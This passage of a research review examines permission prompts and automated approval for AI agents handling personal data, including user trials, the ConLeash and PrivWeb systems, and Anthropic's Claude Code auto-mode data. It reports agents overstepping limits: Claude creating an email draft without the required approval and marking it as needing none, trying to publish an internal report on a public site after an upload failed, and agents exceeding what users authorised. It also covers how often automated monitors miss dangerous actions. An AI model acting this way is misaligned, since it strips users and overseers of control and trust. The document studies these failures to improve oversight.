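| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% | 48.6% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% | 54.3% |

The approval rates for private messages, 73.9% in the standing-rules group and 35.3% in the approve-each-action group, come from different kinds of people. Everyone in the first two groups got the prompt, but in the standing-rules group, the ten people who had chosen "never" didn't, and they were probably the most cautious. If ten people who refused were removed from the approve-each-action group, its approval rate would rise from 12 in 34 to 12 in 24, or 50%. Selection could therefore explain a good part of the gap, though perhaps not all of it.

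The whole-group figures avoid this problem. The assistant read private messages for 54.3% of people with standing rules and 35.3% of people who approved each action. With about 35 people in each group, a gap this size on one action could be due to chance, so the evidence that the rules protected people less comes from all seven actions together.

Yan's trial can't show why people with standing rules approved more. Fatigue is an unlikely reason, because people who approved each action got more prompts and refused more often. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but nobody has tested this. Participants in all three groups reported similarly high levels of control, including those with weaker protection.

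In the model-review group, users approved 46.1% of overreach actions even though the model had flagged all of them. Yan had told these participants that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, so they had reason to suspect a problem whenever a prompt appeared. A more accurate reviewer would not have helped, because the failures came from users approving actions the model had already flagged.

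These refusal rates also provide a rough estimate of d, the chance that a user catches an unwanted request, which the earlier example set at 0.5. For private messages, people refused 65% of the time when they approved every action and 26% of the time when an "ask" rule triggered the prompt. At those rates, the prompt worth 54 seconds in the example would be worth about 70 seconds when users approve every action and 28 seconds when an "ask" rule triggers it.

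### How far Yan's trial can be trusted

Yan assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more people for only the standing-rules group because it was smaller. Later recruits can differ from earlier ones, but when Yan repeated the analysis with only the 94 people from the randomised stage, the gaps were slightly larger, at 25.0 points compared with approving each action and 19.0 compared with model review. The extra recruits therefore didn't create the result, although only 16 people in the randomised stage had standing rules.

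A bigger limitation is that the bank account and messages were imaginary, and people may guard their own more carefully. The trial also lasted only one short session, so it couldn't show whether people revise their rules after a bad experience. The groups differed in several ways at once, including when they made decisions and how broad those decisions were. The result therefore applies to these particular designs and doesn't show that writing one's own rules makes people careless.

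Even the categories did not fully protect privacy. One of the five actions that ran automatically was a search of the user's inbox for trip confirmations. The task required this search, so it wasn't overreach, but it would have run even for a user who had chosen "never" for private information.

A real product would also have to assign each of an agent's tools to a category, which Yan had checked by hand for the trial. Yan separately built a classifier that uses a tool's name, description and input format, and tested it on tools labelled by three people. When Yan simulated a "never" rule, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. It didn't take into account what a particular call would do, so a tool that can read both a shopping list and a medical letter would get the same category for either one.

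### Turning one answer into a narrow rule

Yan suggests that people might commit more readily to narrower rules, such as those covering one recipient or one type of data. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) built ConLeash, a system that uses rules of this kind. It runs on the user's device, between an agent and the tools the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol. Users don't have to write rules before they start, because ConLeash builds them from the answers users give along the way.

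ConLeash first reduces each tool call to four properties: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does, such as reading, writing or deleting. It then compares the call with what the user has already approved. The call runs without a prompt only if it passes all four tests:

```
source       lies within the approved source
destination  lies within the approved destination
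sensitivity  is no higher than approved
effects      are all among the approved effects
```

If any test fails, ConLeash asks. The prompt offers approvals of different widths, such as this file, this folder or the folder above it, and the user's choice becomes the new rule. Suppose a traveller lets an agent read non-sensitive files in a folder called "Lisbon". The rule would apply to later calls like this:

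| Next call | What has changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the hotel confirmation in "Lisbon" | Nothing | Runs |
| Read a letter in "Medical" | Source | Asks |
| Delete the hotel confirmation | Effect | Asks |
| Email the hotel confirmation to a friend | Destination and effect | Asks |
| Read a passport scan in "Lisbon" that the traveller has marked as sensitive | Sensitivity | Asks |

An ordinary "Always allow" for a file tool would also have covered the medical letter and the passport scan, and the deletion if the same tool could delete files. Matt Robb gave similarly broad permission for Marketplace messages. Under a ConLeash rule that allowed only non-sensitive replies, the home address would have triggered a new prompt if the system recognised it as sensitive.

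Users can also state absolute bans in ordinary language, such as never sending files from one folder to anyone outside. ConLeash turns these into rules that no later approval can override. It tracks sensitive data through several steps, so the ban still applies if an agent compresses a private file and then tries to email the archive.

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash with 16 people in sessions of about an hour. In an initial questionnaire, only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they sometimes chose "Always Allow" just to make the prompts stop. Each person did three tasks with ConLeash and three with a conventional choice between "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". In four of the six tasks, the agent eventually went beyond what the user had requested.

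Participants gave a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with conventional prompts. Their earlier answers covered 41.9% of tool calls, so those calls ran without a prompt. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference. In three further tasks, participants wrote 48 bans, and ConLeash enforced 45 correctly. The three failures came from vague wording, such as an instruction not to touch "my photos".

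This is encouraging evidence that people will settle decisions in advance if they can limit what they are agreeing to. In Yan's trial, by contrast, only 26 of 140 rules settled anything. But ConLeash's users chose with a real example in front of them, which may matter as much as the narrower scope.

The study doesn't show that ConLeash protected people better. Li and colleagues report how often participants gave lasting permissions, but not how often they refused when the agent crossed a boundary. ConLeash can only ask again at that point, and protection failed at the same point in Yan's trial. The participants' strong preference doesn't show better protection either, since Yan's participants felt in control whether or not they blocked much.

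Li and colleagues also replayed 50 working sessions from six software developers, containing 1,435 tool calls. They judged that 291 went beyond what the user had previously approved. ConLeash caught 278 of these, a conventional "Always Allow" caught none, and a commercial model reviewer designed to stop inherently dangerous actions caught six. The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers used its definition of a boundary to decide which calls counted. Asking about all 291 would mean an average of nearly six prompts per session, and many of those calls may have been harmless steps in the developer's work.

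ConLeash uses a language model to describe each call, which took 4.69 seconds. At about 29 calls per session, that adds more than two minutes, though Li and colleagues expect to avoid most of the delay by preparing descriptions in advance. Comparing a call with earlier rules takes only 8.2 milliseconds. The rules can't yet include time limits, so a traveller can't give permission for just one weekend.

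ConLeash's rules also don't protect data from a cloud agent's provider, because they treat the agent's working memory as a separate destination from the internet. A user who lets the agent read a folder but refuses to let it send anything outside would still be sharing the folder's contents with the provider.

### Rules that don't fit the next case

It is hard to decide how broad a permission rule should be, whoever sets it. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a platform for comparing permission designs and used it to test six permission assistants with simulated users. User input improved privacy and security, and help from an assistant reduced mental effort. No design was best in every setting, and the results also depended on whether the simulated users behaved realistically, for example by tiring of prompts.

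One of these assistants turned a single decision into a broader rule. According to Yan's summary, a rule that suited one case didn't necessarily suit a later one. For example, a traveller who sends a passport number to an airline might accept an offer to let the assistant share it with "travel companies" in future without asking. The rule would spare them a question when they next book a flight, but it would also cover a hotel comparison site that doesn't need the number.

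A rule limited to one airline would avoid this but prevent fewer prompts. Researchers can use simulated users to test many designs on the same cases, which makes such problems easier to find. But simulations can't establish how often real people would accept a rule that is too broad.

### Predicting the user's answer

A system could also guess what the user would say instead of following explicit rules. Wu and colleagues built such a system from their survey. It gives a language model the user's earlier decisions and a description of the user, including age, education and attitudes to privacy. It also finds people who made similar choices and adds their decisions as suggestions.

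The model was 85.1% accurate overall. It wrongly shared data in 15.2% of cases where the user wanted to refuse, and wrongly refused in 14.8% of cases where the user wanted to share. About one in 14 of the items it shared were ones the user would have withheld.

In the test data, people had agreed to share in 69% of cases, so a program that always shared would have been right 69% of the time, though it would have overridden every refusal. The model was right 66.9% of the time with no record of the user's past decisions, and 77.7% of the time with decisions from one to four earlier tasks. Most of its value therefore comes from the user's past decisions, so its predictions would be least reliable for new users.

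Wu and colleagues also let the model decide only when it was confident. Its accuracy rose from 85.1% to 94.4%, but it decided only 25.9% of requests. At that rate, in an average PrivWeb session with about twenty sensitive items, the agent would decide about five itself and still ask the user about the other fifteen.

The model was most accurate on the least sensitive data. It was always right about fitness goals and hobbies, where people mostly agree, but its accuracy was 71.4% for driving licence numbers, 63.6% for employment details and 59.1% for payment details. For payment details, most errors were unnecessary refusals, which protect the data but delay the task. For employment details and travel history, the model shared 28.6% of what users wanted to keep private.

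Wu and colleagues also left out the hardest decisions, training and testing the model only on answers of "always share" and "never share". On average, these made up less than half of people's choices. In the rest, people asked the agent to check next time. Like Yan's participants, many people preferred to keep the decision open, and acting on a prediction of "share" would override that preference even if the model correctly guessed what they would say today.

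Users' past answers may not be a good guide to what is safe to share. Participants shared unneeded data about 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and a model that learns from such decisions will learn to repeat them. The evaluation also appears to exclude the questions in which the researchers had deliberately added unneeded data, so it provides little evidence of how the model would handle requests for such data.

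### Withholding data unless the user releases it

PrivWeb avoids much of the guessing by treating silence as a refusal. The system that Zhang and colleagues built works like this:

1. The agent requests a web page, either as code or as a screenshot, and PrivWeb intercepts the request.
2. PrivWeb collects all the text in the page's code, including labels and values that aren't visible on the screen.
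3. A small language model on the user's computer identifies personal data and sorts it into 13 classes, such as names, health information and financial information.
4. PrivWeb deletes these items and gives the agent the remaining code, or a new screenshot without them.
5. It highlights the items on the user's screen and lists them in a side panel, where the user can release them.
6. For financial information, IDs, online identities and email addresses, it also pauses the agent until the user decides.

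This design protects only the data its model detects. At its average accuracy of 75.4%, the model would get about five of the twenty items in an average session wrong. Besides IDs, it made errors on email addresses (85.7% accuracy) and online identities (71.1%), two more of the four classes that should pause the agent. If the model misses an ID number, the agent receives it without a pause or a highlight, so the user has no reason to suspect anything.

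PrivWeb also reads only text in the page's code, so it can't detect a number inside an image or an embedded PDF, the formats in which many people store passport scans. Users can click on an item to hide it, but participants rarely did, partly because it would have meant watching the agent constantly.

Checking a page took 6.42 seconds, so checking one at each of the 19 steps in a typical session would add about two minutes. A smaller model cut the time to 4.05 seconds a page, but accuracy fell to 58.9%. A larger commercial model reached 82.1%, but using it would send the unfiltered page to another company's servers, which PrivWeb is meant to prevent.

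### Why health data doesn't pause the agent

PrivWeb ranks health information as "medium" sensitivity, alongside names and phone numbers, so the agent does not pause for it. Zhang and colleagues chose the four classes that pause the agent from their earlier interviews, in which people worried about accounts, passwords and payments. The interviewees mostly used agents for programming, reports and research, so medical records may not have come up much. People who use agents to book hospital appointments might well have produced a different list.

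PrivWeb withholds health data even without a pause, so the lack of one doesn't by itself expose the data. In its test, PrivWeb detected all the health information, though some classes had only about ten examples. But if the agent needs a diagnosis to fill in a form, the task stalls until the user finds the item in the panel and releases it.

The ranking may still affect that choice. The panel shows health data in orange and an email address in red, so a hurried user could conclude that a diagnosis is safer to release. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking could lead people to underestimate some risks. A fixed ranking also ignores the recipient. A diagnosis can do lasting harm if it is given to an employer, while airlines routinely collect email addresses. Pausing for both kinds of data would be safer, but it would interrupt people more often, many times for email addresses that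 nearly every booking form requires.

### The trial with 14 people

Zhang and colleagues tested PrivWeb on 14 people with an average age of 23. Each person did two tasks with the full system, two with a version that showed notices but offered no choice, and two with neither. Thirteen preferred the full system. They rated it significantly better than both alternatives at protecting personal information and preventing unnecessary disclosure.

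People also found the full system less frustrating than notices without control. One participant said of those notices, "It's almost better not to tell me anything at all." The remark makes sense because a live alert without controls gives users a reason to worry but no way to stop the agent.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that knowing about data collection without being able to control it is worse than not knowing. Their interviews offer some support for this, but their ratings don't establish it. Frustration differed significantly only between the full system and the version with notices but no control, not between that version and the one with neither notices nor control.

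The trial found no significant difference in the other five measures of workload, such as mental demand and effort. But with only 14 participants, it was too small to show that PrivWeb adds no burden, as the paper concludes, or that it reduces effort, as the paper says at one point. If the difference between a participant's ratings of two versions had a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a real increase only if it averaged about 1.2 points. It would miss an average increase of half a point about four times in five.

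To show that PrivWeb adds no meaningful burden, researchers would have to decide how large an increase matters, then test enough people to rule it out. They would also need a longer trial, since approval fatigue may take days or weeks to develop. Some participants anticipated this problem, including one who said that if supervising the agent took constant effort, "I might as well do it myself."

The trial relied on ratings and interviews, so it doesn't establish how well people answered the prompts. Some participants said they would share sensitive information whenever the task required it, and one said they no longer cared much because their data had probably leaked already. Such people may not refuse even when the agent pauses to let them.

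### Removing the prompt, the decision or the user's knowledge

All these systems aim to interrupt people less, but when no prompt appears, the user may have decided earlier, software may have decided for them, or the user may not know there was anything to decide.

| Design | When the prompt disappears | Who decides instead | What the user knows about the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Never | Nobody else | What the agent wants to do, beforehand |
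| Model review | When the model judges that an action fits the task | The model | Only what the interface shows |
| "Ask" rule | Never, for the actions it covers | Nobody else | What the agent wants to do, beforehand |
| "Allow" or "never" rule | For the whole category | The user, in advance | The kind of access, but not each case |
| ConLeash | When an earlier approval covers the call | The user, at the first similar call | The limits of the access, but not each case |
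| Wu and colleagues' model | When the prediction is confident enough | The model, by imitating the user | Nothing, unless the agent sends a separate notice |
| PrivWeb | For the nine classes that don't pause the agent | The default, which is to refuse | What the panel lists, if the software detected it |

An "allow" rule removes the prompt and still leaves the decision to the user, but the user makes it with less information. ConLeash reduces this problem because the user decides with one real case on the screen and can limit how broadly the answer applies.

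Model review and prediction move the decision from the user to software. That might be acceptable for a calendar entry, which the user can see and correct, but it is harder to accept for data access, because a user who doesn't know about a disclosure can't object to it. Yan's interface listed every action the model had handled, so participants could at least see what had happened. A commercial agent could run the same review without showing users anything.

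PrivWeb refuses by default, so the data stays protected even when no prompt appears. The rules in Yan's trial and the model by Wu and colleagues lack this protection, because an "allow" rule or a wrong prediction releases the data.

Users are also more likely to notice when an agent wrongly withholds data than when it wrongly shares it. For example, a booking fails if the agent withholds a required phone number, but it still goes through if the agent needlessly shares the user's travel history. Users would therefore mostly correct unnecessary refusals, and a system that learns from those corrections could gradually become too willing to share, unless the agent also told users what it had disclosed.

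## How people answer permission prompts in deployed agents

Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts in one short session. Someone who works with an agent every day can get that many in a morning, and after a few weeks the prompts may look the same. Approval fatigue is the resulting decline in attention, which leads people to approve by habit. The most detailed figures from real use come from Anthropic and cover its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in manual mode stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) or reach the network.

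### What an approval rate can show

Salerno and colleagues cite a 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts, a figure from Anthropic's undated engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published on August 7, 2026, puts the rate at 97%. Neither post includes the number of prompts counted or the period covered, so the rise could be due to new users, new kinds of request, or users paying less attention.

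Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, most of the approvals were correct. As long as users never refuse something they want, the refusal rate is the share of requests that are unwanted multiplied by the share of those that users catch. A refusal rate of 3% therefore fits very different levels of care:

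| Requests that are unwanted | Unwanted requests the user catches | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 97% |
| 6% | 50% | 97% |
| 30% | 10% | 97% |

When a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test, it will usually ask permission to run that test, and the developer has no reason to refuse. A developer who doesn't read the prompts would approve it too, so we can't infer from the approval rate whether developers read them.

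Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they don't approve everything. But a plan describes a whole approach, usually before the agent has done much work, and a user may reject it just to change a detail. A request to run one command gives the user much less to disagree with. That difference may explain the gap between 39% and 3% as much as how carefully people read.

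### Switching the prompts off

Many users avoid permission prompts by approving commands in advance. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run certain shell commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because the agent can write a Python program that reads, sends or deletes any file within its reach. If both figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent one of these two broad permissions.

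Sixty-two percent of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Some of these users work in isolated environments where a mistake does little damage, so this is a sensible choice for them. Others may just want the prompts to stop, like most participants in Li and colleagues' study. Someone who allows all Python commands may be thinking of their own test scripts and not of a program that uploads a folder.

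*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to make an informed decision. At least six reports involved both problems. These counts can't show how risky automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many similar sessions ended without an incident. They suggest that a study of how people answer prompts will miss many review failures, because no prompt appeared in those cases.

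Uninformative prompts are a separate problem from fatigue. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, and some ask only whether to allow "this action". In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% of developers said they check the file a request names, and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title. Neither habit would reveal that an innocent-looking script also reads the user's saved passwords.

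### A planted dangerous command

Researchers can measure how often people catch bad requests only if they know which requests are bad, so Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran even if the tester did.

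Only 143 testers refused, or 13.6%. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a language model reviews actions in the user's place. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

The testers would have added little protection beyond the automated check. They caught six of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%.

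Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. Under the earlier test for a single prompt, with a 1% chance of an unwanted access that would waste three hours, a prompt at these refusal rates saves an average of about 18 seconds early in a session and about 5 seconds later. If answering takes ten seconds, the agent should ask early in the session but not after 50 other prompts.

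This is strong evidence of approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to change the prompt. If fast clickers were more likely to reach 50 prompts, the late group would have contained more careless people from the start, and some of the drop would be due to that difference rather than fatigue.

Fatigue within the session also can't explain most of the failures, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. Some probably already had a habit of approving prompts. Others may not have understood the command, although Anthropic calls it clearly dangerous. People asked to approve each action in Yan's trial caught well over half of the overreach, but they had frequent reasons to refuse, whereas the testers got a single planted command among prompts for ordinary coding work. The studies also differed in their participants and tasks,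 so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most. But it suggests that reducing prompts won't be enough if people still can't tell which requests to refuse.

### How far the test applies to personal data

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving. People may take more care with their own files. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

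The test also used commands rather than requests for data. A command that deletes a project can look alarming on the screen, but a request to open a folder of passport scans looks much like a request to open any other folder. Claude Code's approval rates don't show how people answer requests for data either. Anthropic says Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and searching files run without asking because they can't change anything, so the 97% reflects few decisions about whether the agent may read something.

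Anthropic was evaluating its own product and has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted sessions. It published the result in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default. The programmer Simon Willison accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) pointed out that the check still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

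In its earlier post, Anthropic was more cautious about how the check compares with a careful person. The company had collected 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what an employee had authorised, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

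That kind of error matters a lot for privacy because a check that looks for signs of consent could treat Matt Robb's "Allow Always" as covering the home address. By the August post, Anthropic had added rules about where the agent may send secrets and confidential information. However, neither post compares how people and the automated check handle requests for personal data.

The company also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using a model to grade them for harm. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but people chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems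 themselves.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

People can also supervise an agent by watching it and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working to when it stops, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

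Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, so they have little to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the study lists other possible reasons. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Manual approval was also the default at the time, so new users started with it.

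The most experienced users were also unusual. The data covered only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Someone who uses an agent to book two holidays a year won't get that much practice.

It's also doubtful that interruptions protect personal data. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by their cause:

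| Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To add missing technical context or correct the agent | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To change what they had asked for | 5% |

None of these common reasons is about what the agent had read. "Doing too much" could include unwanted access, but users mostly seem to have been directing the work. Even experienced users left more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

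Anthropic argues that users can oversee an agent well without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. This makes sense for code, because users can usually test the result and undo a bad change. Anthropic also warns in the study that the pattern may not carry over to fields where the agent's work is harder to check. For data access, being able to intervene helps only if the agent waits or the user knows the access is about to happen.

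Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. In a sample of these stops, it offered a choice between approaches in 35%, asked the user to clarify a vague request in 13%, asked for missing passwords or other access in 12%, and asked for approval before an action in only 11%. Most of the questions therefore needed an answer that a user can't give by habit. An agent could ask about data in the same way, for example, "Should I use the passport in your travel folder, or will you type the number in yourself?" That question takes more thought than "Allow?", though nobody seems to have tested whether people answer it more carefully.

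### When current agents ask

Michael and Roesner tested when commercial agents ask for permission by giving each one a fresh account and access to a Gmail account or folder. They repeated the same tasks under every permission setting, then withdrew the permission and checked whether the agent had lost access. In late May and early June 2026, four of the five agents asked for approval frequently at least some of the time: the Claude chatbot, Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork, OpenAI's Codex and ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode.

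The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, had no permission settings for its remote browser. OpenAI described safeguards, including confirmations for high-impact actions and a "watch mode" that required supervision on certain websites. Users could answer these prompts as they appeared, but Michael and Roesner found no way for users to set their own policy.

The software company Spur reports that OpenAI has since retired agent mode and that its replacement, ChatGPT Work, launched on July 9, 2026. In the walkthrough, users of ChatGPT's connected apps had to approve every action covered by a permission and couldn't do so in advance. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* now describes settings that range from asking every time to allowing everything, although not every user gets all of them.

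OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe their current rules in *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* and *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. The table below also covers Claude Code and ChatGPT's connected apps.

| Agent | Before it reads something | Before it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, manual mode | Doesn't ask when it uses its file-reading tools | Asks before most edits, commands and network access |
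| Claude in Chrome, automatic mode | An automated check reviews the action | The same check applies, but the user must approve entering sensitive information into a website |
| ChatGPT Work, cloud browser | Asks before visiting a new website | Asks before bookings, payments and other steps that are hard to reverse |
| ChatGPT's connected apps | Asks under "Always ask", but not under "Allow read actions" | Asks under both of these settings |
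| Gemini in Chrome | Aims to ask before opening sites with highly sensitive financial or health data | Aims to ask before sending messages, submitting forms or changing the user's data, and may hand payments over to the user |

Most of these products treat reading as safer than acting. Similarly, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, agents that companies build for their staff by default need a person's approval only for actions that write or change something. Gemini's rule for financial and health sites is the exception in the table, because it depends on how sensitive the data is and applies before the agent opens the page.

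A single permission to read also tends to cover a lot. In ChatGPT's cloud browser, permission applies to a whole website, not each page or message on it, and the browser stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires. A traveller who let it use their webmail to find a hotel confirmation in March might not be asked again in April, when it searches the same inbox for a passport number.

When the airline asks for the passport number, the traveller's experience would depend on the product. Anthropic's guide prohibits Claude in Chrome from making purchases or handling "sensitive credit card or ID data", so the traveller would presumably have to enter the number. Gemini is meant to ask before it submits the form. ChatGPT Work asks before it confirms the booking, but OpenAI's page doesn't specify whether it would also ask before typing a passport number into an earlier page.

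Google says its Gemini Spark agent asks for permission before every task that involves web browsing. The prompt comes early enough to prevent any access through the browser, but users have to answer it before they know which sites the agent will visit. Users who see it before every such task may soon approve it by habit.

### Approvals the user doesn't hear about

An agent can also skip a permission prompt that its settings require. Claude created an email draft without asking, even though the tool was set to "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. The browser's technical log showed that Claude had marked the request as needing no approval. The user got no notice of this and could prevent it only by blocking the tool entirely.

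A draft does little harm, since nobody receives it until someone sends it. The larger problem is that the setting misled the user about who was deciding. Someone who selects "Needs approval" will reasonably assume that if the agent hasn't asked, it has done nothing that needs approval.

Withdrawing permission could be just as misleading. Once a user had let Claude Cowork read or delete files in a folder, Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw that permission within the app. Cowork's message suggested that the permission would end with the task. A new session started without it, but the old session stayed in the history and still had access if the user reopened it.

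Codex was more open about automatic approval, with a visible setting for automated review that was off by default. The setting covered every tool in a session, so users couldn't let software approve web searches while still deciding about private files themselves. But OpenAI says Codex's requests to control an app on the user's computer still go to the user, even with automated review turned on.

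Auto mode, which automates approval, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans on August 14, 2026. On October 22, Anthropic said it would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Users can switch back, and people who have never chosen a mode get a notice in Claude Code. But someone who dismisses that notice will have a standing rule that Anthropic chose.

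In auto mode, users hear mainly about the actions the check blocks. They don't always hear about those, because Claude first looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked the attempt and prompted the employee to decide what to do next.

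A question like that is rare and comes with an obvious reason, so people may well read it more carefully than the fiftieth request to run a command. Yan's results give reason to doubt this, since participants still approved nearly half of the overreach that a model had flagged for them. If the check lets an action through, the user isn't asked and can learn about it only by watching the agent or checking its session record.

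## Whether people read notices and records afterwards

There seems to be no large study of whether consumers read the records and notices that AI agents give them after a task. But researchers have studied whether people see, understand and act on breach notices, activity pages and reports about phone apps.

### Breaches people hadn't heard about

In a data breach, personal data reaches people who shouldn't have it, and the law often requires the company to notify its customers. Mayer, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Now I'm a bit angry*, asked 413 people for an email address, looked it up in Have I Been Pwned, a public database of breaches, and showed each person up to three breaches that had exposed the address. In 74% of the 792 pairings of a person with a breach, the person hadn't known about the breach. They had known in 18% and weren't sure in the rest.

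Some companies may never have sent a notice, and some people may have read one and forgotten it, so the 74% figure isn't the share of notices that people overlooked. Of the people who did know, only 31% had heard from the company itself. An agent's provider could probably reach more of its users, because it can put the notice in the app where they gave the agent its task.

Many participants also misunderstood what had happened. When asked why a breach had exposed their email address, they blamed their own email habits, such as signing up to many sites, in 53% of answers. They correctly blamed something outside their control, such as the company's weak security or the hackers, in only 14%. Five people who already knew about a breach had changed the password for their email account, possibly because they thought the breach had happened there. In its notice, an agent therefore needs to name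 the company that received the data, or users may try to fix the wrong thing.

News coverage doesn't reliably inform people either. Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia (2021), in *What breach?*, examined people's browsing and found that only 16% had visited a page about any of six widely publicised security incidents. Some of the others could have heard about the incidents on television or from friends, but few people read about an incident even when it had probably affected them.

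### What people did after a breach

About six months later, Mayer, Zou and colleagues asked 108 of the participants what they had done, and reported the results in *Awareness, Intention, (In)Action*, an extended version of the same study. The table leaves out people who had taken the action before the first survey.

| Action | Said they were "very likely" to do it | Said later that they had done it |
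|---|---|---|
| Review credit reports or financial statements | 45.3% | 68.8% |
| Change the password for the breached account | 58.2% | 34.4% |
| Delete the account | 30.5% | 22.6% |
| Turn on two-factor authentication | 31.3% | 12.2% |
| Freeze their credit | 13.6% | 4.5% |
| File a complaint | 5.1% | 0.5% |

People did less than they had planned in every row except the first. Many already checked their bank statements regularly, so they didn't have to start anything new. The others said they did nothing because they didn't care much, it seemed like too much trouble, they forgot, or they felt that nothing would help.

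These are people's own reports, and recorded behaviour looks no better. *(How) Do people change their passwords after a breach?* (Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia, 2020) used data from 249 people whose home computers logged a scrambled version of each password they typed. Sixty-three of them had an account on a site that announced a breach. Twenty-one changed their password for that site afterwards, and only eight did so within three months. Some of the 21 may have changed it for unrelated reasons, so the share who responded to the breach could be lower than 33%.

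The people who changed a password had similar passwords on about 30 other accounts on average. Fourteen of them changed at least one of these within a month, but only about four each. People may well treat an agent's notice the same way. If the agent gave the user's phone number to three shops and the notice names one, the user will probably contact only that one.

Better wording helps a little. *Nudging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory* (Zou, Le and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers advised 1,386 people to change a password exposed in a real breach. Some also read about the possible consequences, some got instructions for changing the password, and some got both. Those who got both were 1.54 times more likely to report changing it than those who got only the advice, which the researchers class as a small effect. Some participants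 tried to change it but got stuck because they had forgotten the old password or no longer had an account.

### Activity pages and phone reports

Companies send breach notices to users, but users have to visit an activity page themselves. In *Are Privacy Dashboards Good for End Users?*, Farke, Balash and colleagues (2021) studied Google's My Activity, which lists a person's searches, videos and map use and lets them delete entries. The page had existed for more than four years, but only 36% of the 153 participants had ever visited it.

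The researchers had everyone explore their own page for two minutes, and people scrolled past about 100 entries on average. A third said they were surprised, and 76% said the page helped them understand what Google collects. Yet 40% became less concerned about the collection, while only 15% became more concerned. Farke and colleagues think people may have felt more in control once they could see and delete their history. The page also doesn't describe what could go wrong, so their reassurance may have little to do with the actual risk.

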